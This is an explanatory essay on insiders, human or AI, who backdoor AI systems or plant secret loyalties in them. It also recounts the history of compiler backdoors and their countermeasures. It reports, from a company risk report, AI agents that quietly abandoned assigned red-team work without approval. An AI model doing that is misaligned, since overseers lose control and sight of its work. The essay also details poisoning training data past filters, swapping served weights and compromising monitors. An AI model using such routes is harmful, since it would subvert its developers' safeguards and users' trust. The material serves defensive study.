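# Protecting AI development teams against insiders who plant backdoors or hidden directions, and the problem of checking the safeguards

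## What a hostile insider can change in an AI system, and why it is hard to check

In AI security, an *insider* is anyone with authorised access to an AI project. This includes employees, contractors, executives and AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks such as programming on their own. Some insiders steal, and others could *subvert* the system they work on, which means secretly changing it so that it serves someone other than its owners and users. For example, an engineer could subvert a coding model by training it to write sound software for most customers but flawed software for one foreign ministry.

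The danger grows as people hand more work to these systems. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports over 1.3 million users of GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform. AI companies rely on *safeguards*, which are people, rules or tools meant to prevent or detect subversion, such as a colleague who reviews code or a filter on the training data. However, insiders also build and run these safeguards.

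### How a model is made, and where an insider can reach it

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which a program uses to predict the next piece of a text. The weights start at random values, and a training program, rather than a person, adjusts them in many small steps until the predictions resemble the examples in the training data.

The work begins with data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of its Claude model, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is text generated by other models. Much raw web text is useless for training, so engineers filter it. A paper on model design, *Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models* (2026), gives a typical sequence: identify the language and extract the text, clean it by simple rules, remove near-duplicates,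 screen for safety, then select for quality. An insider could add documents during this process, or loosen a rule so that particular documents pass. *Data poisoning* means planting behaviour in a model by adding or altering training examples. The engineers who maintain the pipeline would normally see such a change, but probably nobody else would, because no one reads the trillions of words that flow through it. Outsiders can also poison data by publishing text and hoping that a crawler picks it up, but an insider can read the filter's code and write text that will pass it.

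*Pretraining* is the long first phase, in which the model learns to predict text from this huge and varied collection. An insider could alter the training code or tamper with the saved weights. The training team watches the loss, a running measure of how wrong the predictions are. Banerjee and Aarne point out that crude tampering, such as adding random noise to the weights, makes the loss jump. A small amount of poisoned text is unlikely to change the loss, but it can be enough to plant hidden behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic researchers who did this with 250 documents in models of up to 13 billion weights.

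*Post-training* turns the text predictor into an assistant. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) reports that post-training datasets are often orders of magnitude smaller than pretraining datasets, and describes an intermediate phase, midtraining, that uses more specialised data. Anthropic post-trains Claude towards the values in a published document it calls a constitution, and engages workers through outside platforms to compare answers and probe for faults. An insider could add examples of the conduct he wants, or alter the instructions of an AI grader that scores the model's answers. If anyone noticed, it would be the post-training team. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet post-training data less strictly than web data, because most of it is private. This is a reasonable guess, since companies expect hostile text from the internet and may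 not expect it from their own staff.

Evaluators then test *snapshots*, copies of the model saved during training. An insider could drop an inconvenient test, change how a test is scored, or leak the questions into the training data. Other evaluators would have to notice this, and there may be few of them. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), which documents an openly developed model, credits four people with its evaluation methodology and infrastructure. Large companies have more staff and some outside testers, but Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house.

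Safety filters, or classifiers, are usually separate models that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in such safeguards, so an insider who loosened the filters could change what the public can obtain without touching the model. Safety staff would see the change in the logs, provided the logs still worked. The *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the company places before each conversation, is even easier to change, and one added sentence could tell the model to favour somebody. It is also the easiest part to read, but someone with access has to think of checking it.

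In the last stage, serving, the company copies the weights to data centres, where the model answers users. An insider could swap in different weights or a different prompt after all testing is finished. One defence is to compare the *hash* of the running model, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, with the hash of the approved model. Another is *multi-party authorisation*, a rule that no one person can make a given change alone. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough note, reports a suspicion that leading companies audit their models but do not reliably prevent a swap. If so, a swap is probably the easiest attack, since it needs no poisoned data and nobody audits the substitute.

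### Subversion, sabotage, theft and honest error

The simplest form of subversion is a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition known to the person who planted it. The *trigger* is the input or circumstance that activates it, such as a password, a date or the name of a company in a file. A more ambitious form is a *secret loyalty*, a deliberately planted and undisclosed disposition in a model to advance a particular actor's interests. That actor, which may be a person, company or state, is the model's *principal*. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* distinguishes these loyalties by how often they are active, from only when a password is given to every conversation, and by how much freedom the model has to act on them, from inserting one fixed flaw to choosing whatever would help the principal most.

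*Sabotage* means secretly making a system or project work worse, without making it serve anyone. Banerjee and Aarne consider a sabotaged model relatively easy to detect, because its scores on standard tests fall. AI companies and researchers often use the word more loosely. Pistillo and colleagues apply it to any attempt by a model to exploit, manipulate or tamper with a task, research or a system, which would include much subversion.

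A thief, by contrast, copies the weights or trade secrets and leaves the system unchanged. In security terms, theft breaches *confidentiality*, the secrecy of information, while subversion and sabotage breach *integrity*, the assurance that data and systems are free of unauthorised change. Confidentiality has received more attention. RAND, a US research institute, published a threat model and a defensive framework for protecting weights from theft, and Banerjee and Aarne knew of no equivalent for integrity. The public cases also mostly concern theft. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) focuses its discussion of insiders on engineers accused of taking trade secrets, and has only limited information about an intern who allegedly tampered with model training.

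A stolen model has obvious value to a competitor, while criminals after money gain little from corrupting one. Theft also tends to leave a record of file transfers and a victim with grounds to sue. Successful subversion goes unnoticed, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that it is rare. Defences against theft also do not carry over well to subversion. For example, rules that stop weights from leaving the building do not stop an employee whose job is to edit the training data from corrupting it.

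Honest mistakes make checking harder because they can look like sabotage from outside. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's disclosures of August 2026, describes how conversations in which an older Claude model pretended to obey kept getting into the training data of later models. Anthropic had blocked the original source and asked for a marker on those pages so that its filters would discard them. But people had copied the files before the marker existed, someone had misconfigured a filtering rule, and teams had different ideas of who was responsible. The failure lasted through several model generations, until staff found it while investigating odd behaviour in a new model. Each of those mistakes could have helped a patient saboteur. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), summarises Anthropic's distinction between "engineered" misalignment, which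 somebody caused on purpose, and misalignment that emerges naturally. The distinction is clear in principle, but an investigator who finds a wrong setting in a configuration file still has to work out why it is there.

### Who the insiders are

Banerjee and Aarne list foreign intelligence recruits, ideologues and people with personal grievances as possible hostile insiders. They may have the same job and access, and differ mainly in what they want. A recruited spy has help from a government's technical staff and good reason to stay hidden for years, so a backdoor suits them. An aggrieved employee may only want to do damage, and sabotage does that faster than a backdoor. An ideologue might tilt the model's opinions, though a bias present in every conversation will also show up in tests.

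An insider's access depends more on rank than on motive. Junior engineers work directly on data, training code and weights, and attract little notice outside their team. An executive may never open the training code, but can override security controls, describe unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. Executives also have more to gain, since a chief executive with a secretly loyal model could use it to sway policy or public debate. Banerjee and Aarne support their worry about executives with the examples of Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud. None of those involved AI, so they show only that senior people in companies sometimes deceive on a large scale when nobody can hold them to account. The law deters insiders only partly. US espionage statutes apply where a foreign government is involved, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests computer-crime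 law against an employee who corrupts a model through access he was entitled to.

Contractors are also insiders, though they usually work further from the training code. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions a few contractors at data-labelling firms who exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work.

The AI agent is the newest kind of insider and may have the widest access. Anthropic uses Claude models to generate training data, write research code, monitor other agents and assess newly trained models. By August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). An agent with a hostile aim could therefore reach most of the stages above, including several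 where it also works as a safeguard. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes how either a rogue model or a rogue employee could poison the next model's training data or corrupt the code and AI graders that shape it.

An agent's aim might come from a person who planted it or from training that went wrong, and it need not be sinister. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes one of the company's experiments, in which Claude agents had the job of finding data that looks harmless to monitors but makes a model misbehave. One agent grew uneasy, stopped looking for new methods and wrote its decision in a shared notebook. Other agents followed. The automated scores stayed normal, and no person read the notebook for three days. This was not sabotage in the strict sense, because the agent left an open note. An agent that left none would have been much harder to catch.

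Existing rules against insiders mostly do not mention AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues found that most US government definitions refer to "a person" or "personnel", although the same definitions already cover harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", which could include harm done by an AI system. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, complain that specialists in personnel security and specialists in AI have had no meaningful exchange. Human and AI insiders can also act together. Forethought describes a hypothetical employee who knows a password that removes a model's restraints and uses that model to plant a loyalty in its successors.

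### Why a model is harder to inspect than a program

Programmers state what a conventional program should do in its source code. A reviewer can read that code and find a line that sends passwords to a stranger. This protection is incomplete, because Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a tampered compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine instructions, could add a backdoor that appears in no source file. A language model has no comparable text that states its behaviour. It learned its behaviour from examples, and their effect is spread over billions or trillions of weights, none of which means anything by itself.

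Auditors can examine the model in two ways. A *black-box audit* tests only its outputs. This works well for behaviour that appears often, but badly for a backdoor with a well-chosen trigger. If the trigger is a string of twelve random lower-case letters, there are 26¹², or about 95 million billion, possibilities, and a tester who tried a million every second would need some 3,000 years to get through them. A *white-box audit* also examines the weights and the model's internal activity, where a backdoor may leave traces. Banerjee and Aarne think white-box methods often catch what black-box tests miss, but they add that the methods are expensive on large models and that an attacker can design a backdoor to evade them. Forethought was more optimistic about black-box tests. It guessed in January 2026 that they could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the day, but expected this to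 change as models get better at hiding information.

The alternative is to check the model's *provenance*, the record of where its code, data and weights came from and who changed them. Hashes help protect this record, but a matching hash shows only that the served model is the approved one, and the approved model may itself have been tampered with. During training there is no fixed file to compare, because the weights change at every step. Repeating the whole run to see whether it produces the same weights is not a reliable check either, because training normally involves some randomness and even two untampered runs will differ. Banerjee and Aarne would like companies to store the weights, data and settings at each step, but concede that this would probably exceed the companies' storage capacity.

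### The verification problem

Suppose the engineer who maintains the filter that removes poisoned text from the training data is also planting poisoned text. She exempts one website from the filter and labels the change as a fix for false alarms. The filter still catches other people's poisoned text, and its daily counts look normal. A colleague tests it with known malicious samples, a sensible precaution that Banerjee and Aarne also recommend. The filter catches every sample, because none of them comes from the website she exempted.

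The company could require a second person to approve her changes, which helps if that person understands the filter and reads each change carefully. If he leaves the reading to an AI reviewer, the company also depends on whoever trained the reviewer and on its training data, which may have passed through her filter. This is the *verification problem*. A safeguard gives assurance only if it has not been subverted, so it must be checked, and so must whatever checks it. Monitoring a model in use has the same problem. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* notes that an attacker with access to the training pipeline could compromise the monitor. Dividing up the work does not solve the problem either. Banerjee and Aarne suggest separate teams for separate parts of the filter, so that no insider understands the whole, but they admit that this leaves knowledge of the pipeline with very few people.

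Extra checks are useful if they can fail separately. A *shared failure* is a single cause, such as a compromised tool, that defeats several checks at once. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes an accidental one. From May 2025 to April 2026, a classifier for biological weapons risks was not working on a system that about 50,000 contract workers used for 133 million conversations. A switch meant for internal testing had turned off both the classifier's blocking and its logs, so there were no warnings for a reviewer to find. When Anthropic discovered this, it had another Claude model search the stored conversations, and people read the 62 that were flagged as high-risk. The company found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help.

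## Compiler backdoors and the first answer to them, 1974 to 2009

Security engineers faced the verification problem in compilers in the early 1970s, before it arose in machine learning. Reviewers read a program's source code, but users run the *binary* that the compiler produces from it, so a review can be trusted only as far as the compiler can.

### The Multics evaluation

Multics, an operating system that MIT and its partners began designing in 1965, let many people share one large computer. The US Air Force wanted to use it in the Pentagon for staff with different security clearances. Honeywell, which made the system, declined a first proposal to strengthen it, saying it was already secure enough. The Air Force therefore had two of its officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, try to break in. Both had worked on Multics at MIT but had left the team, and they attacked it using computer time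 that the Air Force bought like any other customer. Their 1974 report, *Multics Security Evaluation*, concluded that Multics was better designed than its contemporaries but not certifiably secure.

The Air Force evaluators got into Multics through ordinary bugs. In *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*, Van Vleck, who had written the code that was supposed to protect his password, recalls a meeting at which the evaluators handed it to him on a slip of paper.

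The evaluators also tested whether a backdoor, which they called a trap door, would pass the manufacturer's quality checks and reach customers. They planted one in the version for an older machine, the 645, with a password as its trigger so that testers would not set it off by accident. Honeywell was retiring the 645 and never shipped that version. The evaluators planted another in the development system for the new machine, the 6180, inside a routine that controls which privilege levels can use a piece of data. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reports that Honeywell shipped this one and that the evaluators confirmed its arrival on the Pentagon's computer. They had made it harmless, but changing a single instruction would have made it dangerous.

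Honeywell's quality assurance did not catch the backdoor. The 1974 report briefly hinted that it existed, but about another year passed before anyone found it. General Motors, another Multics customer, discovered it during a security audit when the altered routine returned an odd error. A backdoor without that fault could have gone unnoticed much longer.

Accounts of this episode differ. Van Vleck writes that nobody discovered a back door in any 6180 Multics. Karger and Schell are more reliable on this point, because they planted the backdoor and can name the site where it was found. Anderson, Irvine and Schell make a stronger claim in *Subversion as a Threat in Information Warfare*, writing that the manufacturer could not locate some of the planted backdoors even after being told how they worked. They cite the 2002 paper for this, but its account of the 6180 backdoor mentions only the hint.

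The evaluators also hid their changes by altering Multics's records of when each file was last modified. They had practised on a duplicate Multics at another Air Force site, so that the real attack would produce at most one anomaly for an administrator to notice. An employee of the manufacturer would have found this even easier, with a test machine at hand and a legitimate reason to edit the code.

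Both backdoors were patches to the binary, so nobody could find them by reading the source. One remedy was to compile the whole system again from source, and the Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to deliver the source for this purpose. Karger and Schell saw that this might not be enough, because an attacker could have changed the source too. An attacker could also put the backdoor in the compiler, which would then add malicious code to Multics each time somebody compiled it. The compiler for PL/I, the language of Multics, was itself a PL/I program, so a compromised compiler could also recognise its own source and insert the backdoor into its next version. Karger and Schell thought this more complex than their other backdoors but "quite practical to implement", though they do not report having built one.

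The US government included the idea in its criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book. For the highest class, A1, developers had to generate new versions from source with a compiler that they kept under strict configuration control. This makes later tampering with the compiler harder, but doesn't help if someone has already subverted it.

### Myers on subversion as a neglected threat

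The Air Force ordered an end to its computer security work in August 1976. Four years later Philip Myers, a student at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, wrote a master's thesis titled *Subversion: The Neglected Aspect of Computer Security*. According to the abstract in IEEE's *Early Computer Security Papers, Part I*, Myers distinguished subversion from inadvertent disclosure, where information leaks through accident or error, and from penetration, where an attacker exploits an existing flaw. He argued that a serious attacker would prefer subversion. Such an attacker can plant a backdoor at any time from the first design to production, later use it, and then retrieve the information it exposes.

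More than two decades later, Anderson and colleagues explained why a professional might make this choice. A penetrator has to hope that a useful flaw exists and that nobody repairs it, whereas a subverter creates the flaw they need and can design it to survive upgrades. The subverter can also leave the flaw for someone else to use, even years later. A backdoor in the design is the hardest to remove by patching, because programmers who implement the design faithfully also implement the backdoor.

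Myers's claim was an argument about incentives, and the public record of successful subversion was thin and still is. There is better evidence that subversion is easy. In 2002 Anderson, then a graduate student, hid a backdoor in Linux's network file-sharing code with eleven lines of source code spread over several places. A single malformed network packet switched it on or off. Anderson and colleagues conclude that testing is worthless for ruling out a backdoor with a well-chosen trigger. The 1974 report had made the milder point that teams of expert attackers can show that weaknesses exist but cannot show that there are none.

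As countermeasures, Myers proposed protecting the security-related parts of a system throughout their lifetime and building around a *security kernel*, a small core that enforces all the access rules and is simple enough to verify. A kernel reduces how much code people have to check, but they still have to compile it, and the compiler could contain a backdoor.

### Thompson's self-reproducing backdoor

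Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, built the kind of compiler backdoor that Karger and Schell had described. He explained it in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Thompson credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document" and asked for a better reference. Karger and Schell sent him a copy of their report, and he corrected the citation in a later reprint.

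The lecture begins with a program that prints its own source code. This looks impossible at first, because the program seems to need a copy of itself inside itself, and another inside that, without end. The solution is to use one piece of text twice, once as an instruction and once as material. A version in English would be:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

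A program can print its own source code. Such a program can include any amount of extra code, and every copy it prints will include that code too.

Thompson then showed that a compiler's binary can contain information that is missing from its source. Programmers write some invisible characters as codes, such as `\v` for a vertical tab. To add this code to a compiler, they first have to put the character's number, 11, in the compiler's source. Once they have compiled that version, they can replace the 11 in the source with `\v`, because the new binary already translates `\v` to 11. The number then appears nowhere in the source, but each new version of the compiler gets it from the previous version's binary.

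The attack combines these two tricks. Thompson first changed the source of the Unix C compiler so that when it compiled *login*, the program that checks users' passwords, it added code that gave him full access. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this change, so he added a second one that took effect when the compiler compiled a compiler. It inserted both changes into the new compiler's binary, using the self-reproducing trick to copy its own text. He compiled the altered source once, installed the resulting binary as the official compiler, and restored the clean source.

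| Step | Compiler's source | Binary that compiles it | Resulting binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Clean | Clean | Clean |
| Thompson compiles his changes | Altered | Clean | Subverted |
| He restores the source and rebuilds | Clean | Subverted | Subverted |
| Anyone rebuilds later | Clean | Subverted | Subverted |

In the last two rows, a reviewer could read all the source code of the compiler and the login program and find nothing wrong, because the malicious instructions exist only in the binaries. Each binary gets them from the compiler binary that built it. Recompiling everything, the remedy the Pentagon had paid for, therefore repeats the attack.

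People can in principle read the binary, but they use a *disassembler*, a tool that turns machine instructions into a readable form. Thompson also subverted the disassembler so that it hid the additions. One compromised compiler could therefore corrupt both the product and the tool used to inspect it, an early case of a shared failure. Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, where he worked, and the group never noticed. The subverted compiler never left Bell Labs.

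His moral was that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have used any program that handles other programs, or even the microcode inside a processor, for the attack. Later researchers extended the list to compilers that alter neural networks. Taken literally, the moral rules out using almost any computer. It is also a broad conclusion to draw from one demonstration by a man who knew Unix better than almost anyone, on colleagues who had no reason to suspect him.

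Keeping such a backdoor working is harder. David A. Wheeler calls this difficulty *fragility* in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010), a conference paper from 2005 that he later reposted. The compiler has to recognise its targets, and both the login program and the compiler change over the years. If a rewrite stops the compiler from recognising its own source, the next build will not contain the backdoor. If the trigger fires on the wrong program, somebody may investigate. But Wheeler warns defenders not to rely on this fragility. An attacker can include many narrow triggers, so that one still works when another fails, and programmers will usually mistake a misfire for a compiler bug and work around it.

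In 2009 antivirus companies found something close to Thompson's attack spreading in public. The virus, Induc, altered a standard library of the Delphi programming system so that every program a victim compiled carried the virus to other developers. It did little except spread, and it was cruder than Thompson's version, since an ordinary virus scanner could find it once the companies knew its pattern.

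### Why the obvious checks fail

Several simple defences still require trusting some other program. A customer who gets the source code and compiles it himself must still trust his compiler. A programmer who switches to an interpreted language must trust the compiler that built the interpreter. Comparing a binary with its source by hand is impractical for a program as large as a compiler, and a tool that automated the comparison would be about as complex as a compiler and would need checking too.

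Compiler developers already had a routine check, the *bootstrap test*. They use the compiler to compile its own source, use the result to compile the source again, and check whether the two outputs match. This finds many accidental errors, but it misses Thompson's backdoor because the test relies only on the suspect compiler and its output, which both insert the same addition.

A better idea was to use a second compiler with a different history. Researchers had proposed this since the year of Thompson's lecture, but mostly as a way to produce a clean compiler and use it from then on. Wheeler points out that attackers could then target the second compiler instead. The remaining difficulty was comparing the two compilers' output, because they turn the same source into quite different instructions, and no general method can decide whether two different binaries always behave alike.

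### Diverse double-compiling

Henry Spencer, a programmer, sketched the solution in a very short online post in 1998. Wheeler named it *diverse double-compiling*, identified the conditions it requires, and gave the first public demonstration. His 2009 dissertation, posted as *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), adds a formal proof.

Let A be the binary of the suspect compiler, *s* the source code that supposedly produced it, and T a second compiler, from a different origin, that can also compile *s*. Write c(*s*, X) for the binary that comes out when compiler X compiles *s*. The procedure is then:

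1. Check that the suspect reproduces itself, so that c(*s*, A) = A. This shows that the tester has the right source and settings. It does not show that A is honest.
2. Compile the source with the second compiler, to get B = c(*s*, T).
3. Compile the source again with that result, to get C = c(*s*, B).
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

B will normally look nothing like A, because T has its own way of writing machine instructions. But B was compiled from the source that A supposedly comes from. If A really does come from that source, the two should produce the same output when given the same input. Step 1 showed that A turns *s* into A, so when B compiles *s* in step 3, the result, C, must equal A to the last bit. The second compilation lets the tester check whether two files are identical, which any computer can do at once, instead of whether two binaries behave alike, which nobody can determine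 in general.

The suspect binary takes no part in steps 2 and 3, so a backdoor in it has no chance to insert itself into C.

As a toy example, suppose that a compiler has three jobs, to read, translate and write. The suspect's source defines a compiler that represents these jobs in machine code as `r`, `t` and `w`, so an honest binary of the suspect is `rtw`. The second compiler represents the same jobs as `R`, `T` and `W`, and the processor treats capital and small letters alike. A subverted binary has an extra piece, `x`, which adds a secret password to the login program and another `x` to any compiler it compiles.

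| Step | Honest suspect | Subverted suspect | Both compilers subverted in the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect binary, A | `rtw` | `rtwx` | `rtwx` |
| A compiles its own source | `rtw` | `rtwx` | `rtwx` |
| T compiles the source, giving B | `RTW` | `RTW` | `RTWX` |
| B compiles the source, giving C | `rtw` | `rtw` | `rtwx` |
| Does C equal A? | Yes | No | Yes, wrongly |

The subverted suspect reproduces itself exactly in the second row, so the bootstrap test misses it. It fails the final comparison because C contains only what the source specifies. In the last column, the second compiler has passed the same backdoor to B, so the test gives false assurance. If the second compiler had carried a different backdoor, say `y`, C would have been `rtwy` and the mismatch would have revealed the attack.

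The example assumes that the suspect compiler compiled itself, but often an older compiler with slightly different source built it. For this case, the dissertation uses T to compile the older compiler's source, then uses the result to compile the newer source.

### What the method assumes

Compilation must be *deterministic*, meaning that the same source and settings always give the same binary. Many compilers fail this requirement for trivial reasons, such as writing the time into the file. Wheeler mentions versions of a Java compiler whose output depended on where the program was in memory. Developers can usually fix such problems, but first they have to know exactly how they made the original binary. Wheeler found that many organisations had not recorded enough to regenerate their own binaries, which is a failure of provenance even when there is no attacker.

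The second compiler must be able to compile the source, including any non-standard language features it uses. It can be slow, produce slow programs or lack most features users want, because it only has to compile one program correctly. Wheeler therefore suggests a small, simple compiler that people can examine closely, or even a secret one that an attacker cannot prepare for.

The second compiler must also lack the suspect's backdoor. Wheeler calls it "trusted", meaning only that there is good reason to think it contains nothing that would corrupt this particular test. He suggests choosing a compiler written by different programmers, running it on another kind of processor and operating system, or picking one older than the suspect, because an attacker would have had to plan for a program that did not yet exist. An old compiler downloaded from the internet will not do, because somebody could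 have tampered with the copy, so Wheeler prefers original disks from protected storage. The computer that compares the files must also be uncompromised, and he recommends isolating it from networks.

A well-known objection to relying on diversity comes from an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, in which programmers separately wrote versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict, perhaps because the programmers made mistakes on the same hard parts. Wheeler replies in his dissertation that a self-reproducing backdoor is too elaborate for two teams to both write by accident. Also, Knight and Leveson tested a million inputs, while double-compiling depends on how the compilers handle only one, the source code of the suspect compiler.

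This is convincing about accidents, but Wheeler calls a deliberate attack on both compilers extremely unlikely "by definition" of a trusted compiler. That restates the assumption, which a company that feared an insider with access to both compilers would still have to establish. His case is stronger where he argues that such an attack is difficult. To escape detection, an attacker has to subvert the suspect compiler and every compiler that anyone might use to check it, now or later. Each test by another party with another compiler makes this harder, and the parties do not need to trust one another.

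For the same reason, Wheeler does not recommend using the trusted compiler for everything. An attacker would then need to subvert only that compiler, whereas using it as a separate check forces the attacker to subvert both it and the compiler being checked.

### What a match proves, and what happened when Wheeler tried it

A match in diverse double-compiling proves that a particular binary corresponds to a particular source. Other copies of the compiler could still be malicious, but users could detect them by comparing their hashes with that of the tested copy. More importantly, the source may itself contain a backdoor, which the binary would then contain too. Someone still has to read the source to check for one, though diverse double-compiling makes that reading worthwhile.

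Wheeler describes a *pop-up attack*, which exploits reviewers who read the source of only some versions of a compiler. An insider adds a self-reproducing backdoor to the source of version 2 and removes it from the source of version 3. The developers build version 3 with version 2, so the new binary contains the backdoor although its source is clean. A reviewer who compares the source of versions 1 and 3 will see nothing wrong. Wheeler advises running the test on every release, or at least periodically.

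A mismatch can come from a backdoor, but also from a stray timestamp, an unrecorded setting or an accidental bug in either compiler. The investigator has to trace each difference to its cause, and a clever attacker would try to make the backdoor look like one of the harmless causes.

For the first demonstration, Wheeler used the Tiny C Compiler, or tcc, as the suspect and the widely used GNU compiler, gcc, as the second compiler. The current gcc would not compile an old version of tcc until he removed some inconsistent declarations, and the way tcc handled certain kinds of number caused further trouble. He solved these problems and obtained a match. The match was good evidence that the procedure works on real software, but weaker evidence that tcc was clean, because gcc had also built the first tcc in his chain of versions, so the two compilers did not have separate histories.

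The dissertation then tested a small Lisp compiler, a deliberately corrupted version of it, and gcc, a large industrial compiler. The corrupted compiler failed the comparison, as it should have.

By 2005 there was an answer to Thompson in principle, and by 2009 Wheeler had proved that it works if its assumptions hold. In practice, it was unclear whether anyone ran such checks. When somebody asked in 2004, a gcc developer quoted by Wheeler replied, "I guess we all sorta hope someone else is doing it." Wheeler proposed that government agencies or other trusted bodies test popular compilers and publish the hashes of those that passed. This could work for proprietary software too, because the testers would not have to publish the source.

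### Reproducible builds and a seed that people can read

The determinism that Wheeler required later became the goal of a separate movement. A build is *reproducible* if anyone who uses the same source, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical binary. Bitcoin and Tor Browser developers adopted reproducible builds early because they worried that an attacker who controlled one developer's computer could slip a backdoor into the software that everybody downloads. Several people can compile the release separately and compare hashes, so if one builder is corrupt, that builder's hash will differ from the others.

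Debian, a large volunteer-run version of Linux, began a systematic effort in 2013 to make its packages come out identical each time they are built. Most of the work is tedious. Volunteers remove timestamps, fix the order in which tools process files, and stop programs from recording the name of the folder they were compiled in. Well over nine-tenths of Debian's packages now come out identical in the project's test builds. Reproducing the exact files that users downloaded is harder, and Debian volunteers have more recently set up a service that attempts it.

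Reproducible builds can reveal a builder who cheats, but they do not by themselves reveal Thompson's attack. If ten people compile a program with the same subverted compiler, they will all get the same subverted binary, and their hashes will match. To detect the attack, they need different compilers, as in Wheeler's method, or a compiler for which they can inspect every earlier compiler used to build it.

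The *bootstrappable builds* projects take the second route. Their developers try to build an entire system from a starting binary, or seed, small enough to check by hand. The best-known seed, hex0, is a few hundred bytes long. It converts pairs of characters such as `4F` into bytes and ignores comments. Somebody with a processor manual can check each of its instructions. The developers use hex0 to build a slightly more convenient tool, which builds a simple assembler, which builds a very limited C compiler. After several more steps they reach tcc, then an old version of gcc, then a modern one, and from there the rest of the system. The input at each step is source code that people can read.

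In April 2023 the developers of Guix, another Linux distribution, announced that they had achieved this. More than 22,000 packages could be traced back to a seed of 357 bytes. But the build still ran on an existing Linux kernel, and a ready-made binary of another program directed the steps. A subverted kernel could in theory interfere with every program running on it. A related project, live-bootstrap, has worked on removing the need for an existing kernel by starting from a tiny hand-written substitute.

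Nobody has done the same for the hardware. The processor and its microcode, which Thompson mentioned in 1984, still come from manufacturers whose designs outsiders mostly cannot inspect. The chain of source code above the seed includes several generations of gcc, each with far more code than one person could review. A backdoor written openly into the source of any of them would appear identically in every machine's build.

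## Early AI safety writers ask whether the builders can be trusted, 2001 to 2016

Wheeler's method for testing compilers needs source code that specifies what an honest compiler should do. The first people to write at length about the safety of very powerful AI had no such code, because nobody had built the system they worried about. They usually imagined a small team writing a *seed AI*, a program that could improve its own code and might overtake human intelligence very quickly. Nobody could count on correcting it after that, so the goals its programmers had given it would matter enormously, and the founder was the insider with the most influence over those goals.

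### Programmers' errors and programmers' lies

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out a nearly book-length design for making an AI system "Friendly", or benevolent towards people. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that planned to build one.

His young AI would know very little, so its programmers would type in statements such as "curiosity leads to discoveries". The AI would treat each statement as evidence, and its confidence would depend mainly on how often it expected programmers to say false things. In one example, the AI starts out giving the claim about curiosity a 10% chance. It expects the programmers to make the claim 90% of the time if it is true, and 0.01% of the time if it is false. When they do make it, the AI's confidence rises to

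(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.0001) ≈ 99.9%.

The AI also got the 0.01% from the programmers, so its reasoning is circular. Yudkowsky thought the AI could tolerate this if the programmers only made mistakes. A programmer who is wrong about curiosity may still have taught the AI sound ways of catching errors, and the AI can use them to find the mistake. A liar would corrupt those methods too, along with anything else that might expose the lie, down to the last line of source code. The AI's beliefs and its means of checking them would then fail together, and reassurance from the programmers could not fix that. If the AI puts the chance that its programmers are dishonest at 0.2%, hearing them say they are honest should not change its estimate, because dishonest programmers would say the same thing.

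His answer was *programmer independence*. The AI would treat its goals as guesses and eventually base them on what humans have in common, rather than on its programmers' personal beliefs. Selfish wishes would roughly cancel out because each person favours somebody different, while altruistic wishes would add up. If a programmer's prejudice had got into the source code, the AI would find it by reading the code and remove it.

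This might work if a biased founder sincerely built all the mechanisms for correcting bias, but a founder who wanted the AI for himself could leave them out.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, raised a similar objection in 2003. He wrote that history shows it is dangerous to trust individuals' good intentions, and that rich companies and governments would build the most powerful AIs to pursue profit or power. The institute's guidelines left programmers to define words such as "valid" and "mistaken", so these organisations could define them to suit themselves. Hibbard wanted regulation and an agency to monitor AI development.

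The reply, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Yudkowsky, 2003), conceded that nobody could enforce Friendly AI on a builder who opposed it. But Yudkowsky thought the real danger was accident, since few people want to destroy the world. He found it hard to believe that anyone who understood enough to build such a mind would use it for something "so small and mean" as personal power. He also doubted that government workers could tell from an AI's design whether its morality was safe.

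Yudkowsky's doubt about inspectors was well founded, since even specialists now find a model's weights hard to interpret. His claimed link between skill and good character is much weaker, and he offered no evidence for it. Today's companies can push a model towards chosen values with training examples, which takes engineering skill but no special moral insight. He was writing about a far more powerful system than today's models, so the companies' experience does not refute him, but it gives little reason to rely on a builder's wisdom.

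### The founder as suspect

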